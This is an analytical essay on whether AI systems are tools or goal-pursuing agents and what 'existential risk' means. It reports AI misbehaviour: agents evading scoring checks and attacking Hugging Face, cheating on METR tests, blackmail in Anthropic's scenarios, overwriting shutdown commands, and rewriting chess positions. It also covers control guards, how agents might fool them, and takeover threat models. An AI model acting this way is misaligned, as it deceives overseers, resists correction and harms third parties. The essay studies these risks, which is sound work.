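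LeCun made a similar argument after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents "are doing exactly what they've been asked to do". He blamed badly designed "sandboxes", the closed environments meant to contain the agents, and called such incidents entirely preventable. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, also held OpenAI's management responsible.

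Those who see AI systems as tools may well be right that people are responsible for the harm these systems cause. But knowing who is responsible doesn't show how to control the systems. If a dog bites a child, the owner is to blame for letting it loose, even if she was unable to hold it.

LeCun's description of the agents also fits the optimiser argument, according to which a system can do harm by giving people exactly what they asked for, as happened to King Midas. If agents break into another company because doing so helps with the task they were given, they are pursuing somebody's goal by means that their owners did not want. LeCun and his opponents then differ mainly about how easy such behaviour is to prevent. Even if engineers could prevent it, that is reassuring only if they do so in time. LeCun himself thinks many AI laboratories do not understand cybersecurity. According to Forlini,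 a safety researcher at OpenAI has said the same, but gives it as one of the main reasons why AI may do great harm.

Engineers choose the rewards used in training but not all the tendencies that result, which is a further difficulty for the idea that every goal belongs to a human. For example, nobody who wrote METR's tasks chose GPT-5.6 Sol's tendency to cheat on them. Mueller's supporters can answer that people still decided to train and release the model. This is a good argument for holding companies liable for whatever their models do, but it does not show that the models have no functional goals or that any person selected the ones they have.

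### Building tools on purpose

The remaining claim is that engineers could build AI systems as tools without goals, even if some AI systems have them. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed in 2012 that developers should make tools instead of agents. His example was Google Maps, which finds good routes better than any driver but only displays them. If the driver turns off to visit a café, the software calculates a new route and does nothing to stop her.

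The tool Karnofsky describes works out the best action as an agent would, but then explains it to a person instead of carrying it out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to warn about superintelligence, called such a system a planning oracle in his *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*.

In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler suggested that very capable AI might consist of many services, each with a limited task. In a hospital, one service could forecast how many patients will arrive, another could draft the nurses' rota, and a third could check the rota for dangerous gaps. Together they might do everything a single superintelligent manager could do, without any of them pursuing a goal for the whole hospital.

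In his April 2025 talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio called for a "Scientist AI" that tries to understand the world but has no goals to pursue in it. According to Digital Watch's *Next Phase of Intelligence* (2026), he explained at Davos that engineers would train the system to resemble a scientific law, which predicts what will happen without favouring any outcome. Ohm's law, for example, gives the current in a wire regardless of what the current is used for.

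### The pressure to build agents

One objection to building AI as a tool is that the tool may recommend that it be given more control. *Tools want to become agents* describes a planning system asked for the best way to reach a goal with its owner's resources. The most effective of those resources may be the AI itself. If a hospital asked such a tool how best to cut waiting times, the tool could honestly advise the managers to put it in charge of the beds. The managers could still refuse, but they would be rejecting advice from a system whose advice had usually been good.

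The essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents have an economic advantage over tools. A system that needs a person to approve and carry out every action can work only as fast as that person. A hospital with an agent, for example, can reassign beds at three in the morning without waking anybody up. Gwern also thinks that agents will be more intelligent, because they can act in order to learn instead of relying on the information people give them.

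*Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that engineers may not get docile tools even if they want them, because training a model to be more effective tends to make it more driven. It cites a test in which OpenAI's o1 model left its test environment to fix what was broken. Developers also build agents deliberately because customers want them.

Defenders of the tool argument can point out that a model acquires much of its ability by learning to predict text, before engineers train it to act. If prediction alone produces this much ability, Gwern was too pessimistic about what a system can learn without acting. But turning a predictor into a simple agent takes little more than a short program that prompts the model for the next step, carries it out, feeds back the result and repeats.

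Gwern has been largely right about the market, since by 2026 people were widely using agents that could work for hours. But demand for agents does not settle whether people should permit them. Airlines could save money by flying large passenger jets with one pilot, but regulators do not allow it. Drexler did not expect agents to disappear, and a comment on *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as assuming that worries about agents are important. The commenter adds that someone could turn almost any successful AI into a dangerous agent, so this danger is hardly a reason to give up research on tools in particular.

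### Goals built in or left out

By 2026 LeCun and Bengio disagreed about whether a safe AI should have goals. According to *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), a blog post about their dispute, Bengio said at a summit in Delhi that year that AI should make predictions without any goal. He argued that goals could give it drives and desires that bias it in dangerous ways.

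In an interview with TIME, Yann LeCun proposed hard-wiring objectives into an AI system so that it could not produce an output that broke its guardrails. He thought that writing the guardrails would be somewhat like writing laws. Laws have loopholes, but LeCun had argued in 2019 that machines would be easier to govern than people because engineers can change a machine's objective directly. That would be an advantage in a machine with a written objective. A current language model does not necessarily have one, so engineers mostly have to train it further and hope that its tendencies change.

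LeCun's conclusions have changed less than the technology has. In 2019 he told Russell that essentially no AI system was autonomous, because each one carried out its task without regard to the objective that had shaped it. Until someone had the beginnings of a design for an autonomous machine, he said, they were arguing about the sex of angels. That answer is much harder to defend now that agents can plan and act for hours. He argued at the Delhi summit that AI was far from human-level intelligence and was best understood as a tool to amplify people, according to French Tech Journal's *Yann LeCun Pushes Back on AGI Hype at India AI Summit*. In Seoul in October he called an AI takeover science fiction, as Park (2026) reports in *Yann LeCun: "AI Rule of Humanity Is Science Fiction"*. He said that current AI is not clever enough to control humanity, and that progress will be too gradual for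 a machine with superhuman powers to appear suddenly.

These claims are about AI's abilities and how much warning people will get. They could be true of an AI with dangerous goals, and they could stop being true as AI improves. His argument about evolution and testosterone, by contrast, would apply equally to a superintelligence.

Bengio has moved in the other direction. In 2019 he thought that machines capable of foiling human control were probably not near, and he agreed with LeCun that the real problems were quite different from the *Terminator* films. By April 2025 he was warning of self-preservation, deception and loss of control in AI agents, and in November 2026 he told CBS News, in *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, that the danger was growing. He does not expect everyone to stop building agents, so he also wants to use Scientist AI as a guard. The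 agent would propose an action, the predictor would estimate how likely the action is to cause harm, and the action would go ahead only if:

P(harm | action) ≤ t

Here *t* is the highest risk that people are willing to accept. The managers have to choose it, because the predictor has no preferences about what happens. The right number depends on how many actions the agent takes. If *t* is 0.1% and an agent takes 1,000 independent actions in a night, each with exactly that chance of seriously harming a patient, the chance of at least one serious harm is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. The guard would therefore have to judge such an agent's whole plans as well as single steps.

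Bengio himself raised another difficulty during the 2019 debate. LeCun had suggested using one powerful AI to set another's objectives, and compared this to training one network to make images while a second learns to distinguish them from real ones. Bengio answered that such judging networks tend to be biased, and that a network trained against a fixed judge does not learn what its designers want. His own guard would be less exposed to this problem if it only blocked actions and was never used as a reward. But if engineers trained the agent on which of its plans the guard had allowed, the agent could learn to propose plans whose dangers the guard underestimates.

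## Evidence on whether current systems pursue goals

People who call AI a tool and people who fear it as an optimiser disagree about what a system will do when something gets in its way. Researchers can observe what it does, and since 2025 they have had evidence from experiments and one serious accident.

### Signs of a functional goal

The most direct test is to block the system's usual way of reaching an outcome and see whether it finds another. If the hospital's system kept assigning patients to a short-stay unit that had closed, it would only have learned a routine. Psychologists similarly distinguish goal-directed behaviour, which depends on what an action will achieve, from habit, which depends much less on it.

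Consistency across wordings is also evidence of a goal. A system that shortens waits when managers write "cut waiting times" but not when they write "see patients sooner" is reacting to a phrase. Trade-offs are further evidence. Suppose the system normally avoids moving patients at night, but moves them when it can't meet the time limit any other way. It is then giving up one thing for another, which a habit would not explain well.

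Each sign of goal pursuit can mislead. A program stuck in a loop is also persistent, and a thermostat keeps heating a room after someone opens a window. Functional goals come in degrees, so it helps to ask how many kinds of obstacle a system can overcome.

### How much of its ability a model uses

A model that fails at a task may lack the skill, or may have the skill and not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two with this score:

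GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result for its ability − random result)

Each result is an average over many attempts. A model scores 1 if it uses all its ability and 0 if it does no better than chance. Suppose it has to build the tallest tower it can from two of four blocks. Random pairs average 15 cm, and the model would average 17 cm if it used all its ability. If its towers average 16 cm, it scores 0.5.

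In the actual task, the model did not know the heights of the blocks. It could measure them as often as it liked, but each measurement had a typical error of about 10%. The researchers first had it estimate the height of a single block as a separate task, and used its errors to calculate how tall a tower it should be able to build. In other tasks it had to build two towers as close in height as possible, sometimes with a 20% chance that a random action would replace the one it chose.

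Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025, and most did not fully use their abilities. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each block, then took only one. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not nearly enough to make it use its full abilities.

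They also tested persistence by making a 15-block tower fall while the model was building it. The model could then start again or give up. Apart from Google's Gemini models, the models that scored higher on the other tasks were also more willing to rebuild. This suggests a fairly stable trait, though all the tasks involved blocks.

These results offer only limited reassurance to anyone worried about relentless optimisers. The models pursued their goals rather weakly, but Everitt and colleagues measured only pursuit of the goal in the instructions. They point out that training may have taught models to keep answers short or finish quickly, so a model that stops measuring early could be pursuing one of those aims instead. The models tested are also more than a year old.

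### Whether a model's preferences fit together

If models merely repeat opinions from their training text, their preferences might be a jumble. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested this with 23 models and 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They repeatedly asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer, swapping the order of the options and combining the answers. Then they looked for utilities that would reproduce the choices:

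P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

- P(x over y) is the probability that the model chooses outcome x over outcome y.
- μ is an outcome's average utility, and σ² is how much that utility varies from one answer to the next.
- Φ converts the result into a probability, using the bell curve.

If x's average utility is one point higher than y's and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

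The fit improved as models became larger. Larger models also had fewer cycles in their preferences, where a model prefers, for example, a parrot to a piano, a piano to a holiday, and a holiday to a parrot. If coin flips decided each preference, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle. In the largest models, fewer than 1% did.

Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American ones. Larger models also gave lower rankings to outcomes in which their own strong preferences would later be reversed, which resembles the goal-keeping that Bostrom predicts. But they also gave lower rankings to outcomes that would give them coercive power. Mazeika and colleagues do not claim that current models actively resist changes to their values.

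*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that coherence alone is uninformative. A system can rank outcomes consistently without pursuing any of them, just as a restaurant guide can rank every restaurant in a city without getting anyone a table. Mazeika and colleagues partly answer this objection. When they asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. Larger models also valued some situations for what they were likely to lead to. This pattern disappeared when the researchers made the stated probabilities unrealistic, which suggests that the models were responding to causes and effects. But the models only had to name a painting, and none had to overcome an obstacle to save one.

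The rankings may also be unstable. Mazeika and colleagues note that a model may deny valuing one country's people above another's if someone asks it outright, so the preference depends on how the question is asked. Their method can also hide a model's sensitivity to the order of the options, because a model that always picked the first one would be scored as indifferent between the two outcomes. Shaw and colleagues' finding that irrelevant emotional context shifts models' moral judgments also suggests instability. Models may have a fairly coherent ranking when researchers average over many answers, but still not act on it reliably in any one conversation.

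### Agents in conflict with their operators

In 2025 Anthropic tested what AI models do when a task conflicts with the wishes of the organisation they work for. It gave them considerable autonomy in fictional companies and put obstacles in the way of their goals. In one scenario, a model could learn from emails that an employee who might block its goal was having an affair, and some models used this to blackmail him. Anthropic reported that models from every major developer tested showed at least some willingness to commit harmful acts such as blackmail and corporate espionage. In extreme scenarios, they took actions that could have led to someone's death. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use at the time. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's account in a study of how anthropomorphic wording affects readers.

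These experiments appear to meet the blocked-route test, because the model has an objective, a person stands in the way, and the model finds a means that nobody suggested. In another experiment from that period, researchers asked models to shut themselves down partway through a series of math problems. Some overwrote the shutdown command, even after being explicitly told not to.

### The case for a duller explanation

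In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) doubt that experiments like these show what they seem to show. They work at the UK's AI Security Institute and take the risk of AI escaping control seriously. But they think research on "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend, is repeating the mistakes of an earlier field.

In the 1960s and 1970s, psychologists taught apes to sign. A chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", and many researchers concluded that apes could learn language. Herb Terrace, who had hoped to prove this with his own chimpanzee, Nim, recorded and counted everything Nim signed. He found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it, and that Nim mostly repeated signs until he got what he wanted, as in one string of 16 signs demanding an orange.

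A more mundane explanation for the AI's behaviour is role-play. A good actor can play a gangster convincingly, even when improvising, but this does not predict how he will treat his neighbours. A model can likewise play whatever part its instructions give it. If the story contains an affair, a threatened project and private emails, the model may turn to blackmail because many such stories do.

The instructions may also be contradictory. In some experiments, researchers told a model to achieve its goal at all costs, then gave it information or an order that conflicted with that instruction, so it had to disobey something. Summerfield and colleagues compare this to telling a model to recommend one dessert and also informing it that another is better. The model might waver between the two, but this wouldn't be considered a threat to humanity.

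Such scenarios also do not show how often the behaviour would occur elsewhere. The supplementary material for the blackmail experiment acknowledges that its scenario closed off other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure.

Summerfield and colleagues find weak methods in other studies. In one, researchers instructed models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, found that they did, and warned of models hiding their abilities. The result is equally good evidence that models follow instructions. People who retell the famous story of GPT-4 deceiving a worker on the website TaskRabbit usually leave out that a researcher suggested using the site and did the browsing. A study of cheating at chess counted some merely unexpected moves as attempts to confuse the opponent, but its main claim holds up for OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the position on the board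 in 74% of games.

The criticism is strongest on frequency, because an invented emergency can show what a model is capable of but not what it will do in ordinary use. The role-play objection is a weaker argument against the existence of functional goals, because a blackmail email that a model sends in character still reaches the employee. It matters more whether the behaviour depends on the role. If it does, developers can prevent much of it by changing the instructions, and it should be rare where nobody has given the model a role.

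### Separating the explanations

Later work only partly separates these explanations. In the experiments on virtue training, models based on the same system read the same office emails, but how often they acted against their managers' decisions depended on how the researchers had trained them. The shared scenario cannot explain that difference, but the training may have changed the role each model played.

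GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in METR's tests even though they had few dramatic elements, with no adulterous executive and no threat of replacement. The cheating is therefore hard to attribute to a lurid story, but it could still be a narrow habit that training rewarded. Better evidence of goal pursuit would show a system changing its methods as it met one obstacle after another.

### The Hugging Face incident

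Such evidence came from OpenAI's own research environment, though not from a planned experiment. According to OpenAI's technical report, in May 2026 OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent in training an impossible task. The agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files it could not reach because it had no internet access. It kept looking for a solution and tried and failed to break through the restriction. Four days later, an agent that needed a different missing file left a note asking any other agent to share it. A spreadsheet task is close to the innocuous cover story that Summerfield and colleagues had asked for, but a few cases selected afterwards cannot show how common such behaviour was.

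In July OpenAI ran a test of hacking skill with tens of thousands of agents and reduced safeguards. Each agent had to break into a program using one specified weakness, which was unintentionally impossible for perhaps 30% to 40% of the programs. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

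OpenAI concluded that the agents' actions were an unintended by-product of trying to solve the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also calls those actions misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks. Wijk and colleagues describe the agents' aim differently. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks, but they expected a scoring program to check how they had got those answers. They spent days trying to find out how the program worked so that they could fool it, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning more about the scoring. OpenAI was not running such a check, and the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

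Impossible problems reveal the difference between trying to solve a problem and trying to get a passing result. An agent whose only goal was a genuine solution would have no reason to continue once it had concluded that none existed, but many of these agents continued after reaching that conclusion.

An AI model sorted the reasons that 100 agents had written down as they joined the attack. Each agent could have several reasons, and the investigators did not have time to check the sorting carefully.

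| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to their task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The agents' behaviour shows at least two of the signs of a functional goal. First, when one route failed, they tried others, and they divided the work among themselves. Second, some risked or ended their own attempts at the test to gather information that only the others could use. One agent cancelled such an experiment after estimating that it had less than a 5% chance of any benefit and perhaps more than a 20% risk of harming its own score. There is less evidence on whether the behaviour would persist if the instructions were worded differently, because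 all the agents had much the same kind of instructions. But agents with many different tasks, built on two different models, worked toward the same end.

Fortune (2026) suggested in July that the models might not have considered their work cheating, and quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Carreira may be right about the lack of malice, but the investigators found that agents often wrote that their actions were outside their task. One acknowledged this and added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part. In a separate case, an agent vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access, and the agent that had proposed it complied. Such objections rarely changed what the agents did, and the investigators found no agent that tried to alert a human.

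More mundane explanations remain possible. A hacking test encourages hacking, and OpenAI had trained agents to work together in some circumstances, so an agent may have treated messages from others as instructions. The main model had also been in training while agents were already leaving each other notes, and could have picked up the habit then. The investigators relied heavily on an AI model to read the records, and an agent's written reasoning may not accurately describe what caused its actions. The 1,200 agents were also a small fraction of tens of thousands, though many of the others may have had tasks they could solve, or never come across the messages.

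Still, obedience is a poor explanation, because the instructions told each agent to use only the specified weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. Habit explains the first note better than it explains several days of changing plans. And if a set of habits reliably gets a system past new obstacles and to the same outcome, those habits amount to a functional goal.

### Which tool arguments survive

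The incident is strongest as evidence against the strict claim that only people have goals and AI systems lack even functional ones. People wrote the test and chose the training rewards, but nobody asked the agents to deceive a scoring program. LeCun's remark that the agents were doing exactly what they had been asked is true only if "asked" means "rewarded for passing". The incident doesn't undermine Mueller's view that people are responsible for what AI does, since OpenAI chose to run the test with reduced safeguards.

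The evidence is also consistent with Pinker and LeCun's claim that intelligence does not produce a drive to dominate, since the agents' goal was to pass a test. But 66 of the 100 gave wider access to infrastructure or login details as a reason for attacking a company, which is a small example of what instrumental convergence predicts. The agents were also willing to end their own attempts. This is harder to reconcile with the prediction that agents will preserve themselves, unless they shared a goal for which their own survival mattered little.

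The 2026 OpenAI incident is little evidence against proposals to build AI that only predicts or advises, because the systems involved were agents from the start. It is evidence against the reassuring prediction that a machine without needs will give up when conditions become unfamiliar. The models that Everitt and colleagues tested in 2025 often did stop early, but OpenAI called the main model in the 2026 incident the "highly-persistent internal model". OpenAI lists among its lessons that persistence is valuable but can amplify misalignment.

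A system's behaviour can establish that it has some functional goal but leave doubt about which one, as the differing accounts by OpenAI and the outside investigators show. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that good behaviour is becoming a weaker sign of good goals, since a system with other goals may behave well because that is useful to it. This is a reason to examine a model's internal activity too, from which Mazeika and colleagues could predict a large model's preferences fairly well. Their finding makes it less likely that the preferences are an accident of phrasing, but it does not show that the activity they measured causes the model's choices.

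The evidence also does not show that the model cares. When agents discovered one another's messages, one wrote "OH MY GOD!" A person who wrote that would almost certainly be excited, but the model learned to write from people and might produce the same words without any excitement. Some agents ended their own attempts in order to help others. In a person, such a sacrifice would be strong evidence of caring, because people usually want to go on living. But if an agent does not care whether it continues, it loses nothing by stopping, and the same act is very weak evidence of what it wants. Searle and Boden could therefore accept everything the investigators found and still deny that the agents wanted to pass.

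## What the dispute means for calling AI an existential risk

AI systems could do great harm whether or not they want anything, and people often call this danger "existential". But the word has a fairly exact definition in the academic literature, and even terrible harm does not always fit it.

### Extinction and lost potential

Bostrom (2013), quoted in Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), defines an existential risk as one that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life early or to cause "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The philosopher Toby Ord defines it as a risk of human extinction or of a loss of potential from which humanity could never recover. Swoboda and colleagues note that this includes a permanent collapse of civilisation and a dystopia that nobody can escape. They use the term mainly for extinction,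 because most of the debate about AI is about that.

By Bostrom's and Ord's definitions, the number of deaths alone does not determine whether an event is an existential catastrophe. A war that killed half of humanity would be the worst event in history, but it would not qualify if the survivors could rebuild. A worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would qualify even if it killed no one.

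Whether an outcome counts as an existential catastrophe also depends on whose future the definition covers. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) mentions a paper that suggests preparing humanoid robots as humanity's "heirs". If such robots outlived humans and built a good civilisation, a definition limited to human beings would count the outcome as a catastrophe, but Bostrom's might not, since intelligent life from Earth would continue.

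"Risk" is ambiguous too. Kasirzadeh points out that it can mean an unwanted event, its cause, its probability, or its probability multiplied by its size. Someone who calls AI an existential risk may mean only that it could cause an existential catastrophe, as a very large asteroid could, but a listener may think they mean that the catastrophe is likely.

### Which outcomes qualify

The optimiser argument ends in an outcome that would clearly be an existential catastrophe, since a system that took permanent control would leave humanity with little say in its own future. But the argument's better-supported steps lead only to harm from which humanity could recover, as in the hospital example. An existential catastrophe also requires a system that successfully resists correction, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

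The tool argument, even if sound, does not rule out an existential risk, because people can do terrible things with tools. Swoboda and colleagues treat accidents and misuse as one of the two main ways AI might lead to extinction. They cite Urbina and colleagues, who showed that an AI system built to design medicines could easily produce thousands of candidate chemical weapons instead. Making a weapon takes much more than a list of molecules, and a chemical weapon could hardly kill everyone. An engineered disease might come closer, and an AI could help design one without having any goals.

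The philosopher Nir Eisikovits makes the flourishing argument in Scientific American's *AI Is an Existential Threat*. He expects humanity to survive AI but with a poorer way of life, and he calls this danger existential "in the philosophical rather than apocalyptic sense". He expects people to get worse at everyday judgments, such as whom to hire or who should get a loan, as they leave more of them to algorithms. He also thinks that recommendation software takes away happy accidents, and that chatbots are putting an end to the writing assignments that teach students to think.

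By Bostrom's or Ord's definition, a poorer life is an existential catastrophe only if the loss is drastic and permanent. Eisikovits does not argue that it would be permanent. Even Heidegger, who considered thoughtlessness a greater danger than a world war, believed that thoughtless people keep the capacity for thought. Vallor and Leo XIV, who hope for better uses of technology, also write as if people could still repair the damage.

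Using "existential" for both dangers can lead to a mistake like the one Müller and Cannon found with "intelligence". A reader who accepts that AI is an existential threat to human judgment may wrongly take this as a reason to expect extinction. Eisikovits avoids the mistake by dismissing the apocalyptic scenarios as science fiction, partly because the AI of 2023 could not plan the many steps they involve. That reason is much weaker now that agents have spent days planning an attack on another company.

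### Catastrophe by accumulation

Kasirzadeh offers a way to connect everyday harms with existential ones by distinguishing two kinds of risk. A *decisive* risk is the risk of a sudden, enormous event, such as a superintelligence seizing control. Ord thinks an existential catastrophe must be of this kind. An *accumulative* risk comes from smaller disruptions that build up and weaken society's ability to recover, until another shock causes an irreversible collapse.

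She illustrates accumulative risk with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Faked videos have left people unsure what to believe, governments watch their citizens closely, and household devices give criminals a way into larger networks. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash already unstable financial markets, and riots follow. Years of disinformation have made people too distrustful to cooperate, so governments cannot organise a common response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

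No system in this story has to be superintelligent. The blackout is so destructive because of the earlier damage, much as a mild infection can kill a patient who is already weak.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and gives the example of COVID-19, which spread from one region and soon disrupted economies everywhere. This is a good reason to expect a collapse to be global, but most economies recovered from the pandemic, so it is a poor reason to expect the collapse to be permanent. She would still need to explain why the survivors could never rebuild.

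A weaker claim is easier to defend. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms from AI may make other existential risks worse. In its simplest form, the idea is:

P(catastrophe) = P(shock) × P(no recovery | shock)

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the chance of a global shock this century is 10%, and the chance that humanity would never recover from it is 1%. The chance of an existential catastrophe is then 0.1%. If reliance on AI raised the chance of never recovering to 2%, the chance of an existential catastrophe would double to 0.2%, even if AI did not cause the shock.

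The flourishing argument could support a claim of this sort. If hospital staff can no longer run the emergency department without software, they will cope badly when a cyberattack disables the software. But their first problem would be a lack of practical skill. If they had also stopped asking what an emergency department is for, that might matter more in the following months, when people had to decide what to rebuild.

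### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a different route, which needs neither a shock nor an AI with a wrong goal. They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to work. They think the second reason is easily overlooked.

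In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. Businesses make what people want because people have wages to spend. A government wants healthy, educated citizens partly because it depends on their taxes, and even a dictator needs soldiers, who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

If AI does the work more cheaply, a company that insists on human employees will lose to one that does not, and a country that insists on human officials may fall behind its rivals. Wages stop being people's main source of money. The government then depends on taxes from AI companies, much as some oil states depend on oil revenue, and has less reason to listen to its citizens. Automated police also make it easier for the government to prevent protests.

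These changes reinforce each other, because companies that profit from automation can spend their profits to influence laws and public opinion. Some remedies also shift the problem from one area to another. If the state taxes AI companies and gives everyone an income, people will be able to buy food, but they will rely on the state, which will no longer need them.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative* disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have less and less influence over what happens. In *absolute* disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI companies outbid them for land and energy. Both could be hard to foresee. In a simple economic model in the paper, wages rise as automation spreads, then collapse before automation is complete.

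The tool argument does not rule out this scenario, because every AI system in it could be a tool that did exactly what its owner asked. A hospital could dismiss its nurses one ward at a time, for good financial reasons, without any system steering toward that result.

The philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that people would resist. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, includes feedback that makes matters worse but none that would slow the process. People react to what they expect as well as to what has happened, as customers do when they hear that their bank may fail. Long before they became powerless, they might strike, vote for restrictions or refuse to use AI.

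Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but they think competition would weaken it in every country and industry at once. Whether resistance could succeed seems to depend mainly on timing. A nurses' strike can close a hospital only while the hospital needs nurses, so resistance would have to come early, when the harm was still small and the benefits were obvious. Jedlička gives a reason to think it might, since he expects people to respond to the mere prospect of very advanced AI. But he also expects such a response to bring serious social conflict, so his argument is only partly reassuring.

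### What the flourishing argument would need

Gradual disempowerment resembles the flourishing argument, since in both cases obedient machines take over what people used to do. But they are about different losses. A population could deliberate beautifully about how to live and have no power to act on its conclusions. Or it could keep all its votes and wages and no longer think about what to do with them. To get from a loss of judgment to an existential catastrophe, someone would have to add at least three premises:

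1. **Scale.** The loss affects nearly everyone, including societies that try to avoid it.
2. **Severity.** What remains is a drastic loss of humanity's potential, and more than a somewhat poorer life.
3. **Permanence.** Later generations cannot recover what was lost.

Kulveit and colleagues help most in explaining how the harm could reach the scale of an existential risk. If companies and countries that keep humans in charge lose to those that do not, being thoughtful could not by itself protect a society.

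How severe an outcome is depends partly on values. Kulveit and colleagues consider relative disempowerment an enormous loss of potential even if nobody's life gets worse, because humanity could no longer direct its resources toward goals it chose. The flourishing argument rests on a similar value judgment, and someone who cares only about how well people's lives go could reject both.

Permanence is the hardest to establish. Suppose that a society which has lost the habit of judgment has a 50% chance of recovering it in any century. The chance that it is still lost after ten centuries is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. A steady chance of recovery, however small, makes eventual recovery practically certain if humanity lasts long enough. The result changes if recovery becomes harder with time. If the chance is 50% in the first century, 25% in the second, 12.5% in the third and so on, the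 chance of never recovering is:

(1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.25) × (1 − 0.125) × ... ≈ 0.29

The argument therefore needs a reason why recovery would keep getting harder. A loss of judgment alone is not obviously enough, because each generation of children starts asking questions again. Gradual disempowerment might make recovery harder over time if people lost the means to act on their answers. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons why disempowerment would be difficult to reverse, but they don't show that reversing it would be impossible.

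### AI as a normal technology

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that AI will become a superior mind. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world greatly but over decades. Factories took a long time to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and working methods around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

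Skeptics doubt that anyone would let a system control important resources before it had proved reliable with less important ones. A hospital, for example, would probably try a scheduling system on one ward before connecting it to all of them. Testing systems this way, they argue, would give people time to correct a badly chosen goal.

The argument is strong against scenarios in which AI transforms everything within months, and it fits the experience of most industries. But slow adoption by customers does not protect against accidents at the companies that develop AI. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking one of OpenAI's own tests, so the attack did not depend on customers adopting them. Gradual disempowerment is also compatible with slow adoption, because Kulveit and colleagues assume no sudden leap in AI's abilities.

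### A review of 81 papers

Bareis and colleagues examined how well academic papers support the idea of an existential risk from AI. In September 2024 they searched two large academic databases and found 233 entries. They removed duplicates and papers that did not really address the subject, which left 81 papers. At least two of the three researchers read each one.

They found that many papers define AI by comparing it with human beings, and that a considerable share link the loss of control to consciousness, sentience or similar states without showing how a machine could acquire them. Probability estimates are very common. One paper suggests that a type of agent based on language models could reduce the chance of an existential catastrophe to about 0.05%, while another argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Almost none of the papers consider the chips, money, political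 decisions and infrastructure that such an AI would need.

These are serious faults in a literature that influences governments. In 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, repeated a warning about extinction from AI in a speech to the European Parliament. But Bareis and colleagues also conclude that the futures in these papers are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible developments that policymakers should give priority. The weakness of the papers cannot establish that. The optimiser argument does not require consciousness, so papers that rely on consciousness are poor evidence for or against it. Bareis and colleagues also acknowledge that their review left out books, blogs and other work outside the two databases, where much of the debate takes place.

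### Whether the word distracts

Critics also say that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI is doing now, such as biased decisions and misinformation. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* made this argument, and *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replied by asking why people should not care about both. Bareis and colleagues answer that politicians and the public have limited attention. That is true, but time spent on extinction could replace time spent on something unrelated to AI, rather than time spent on biased software.

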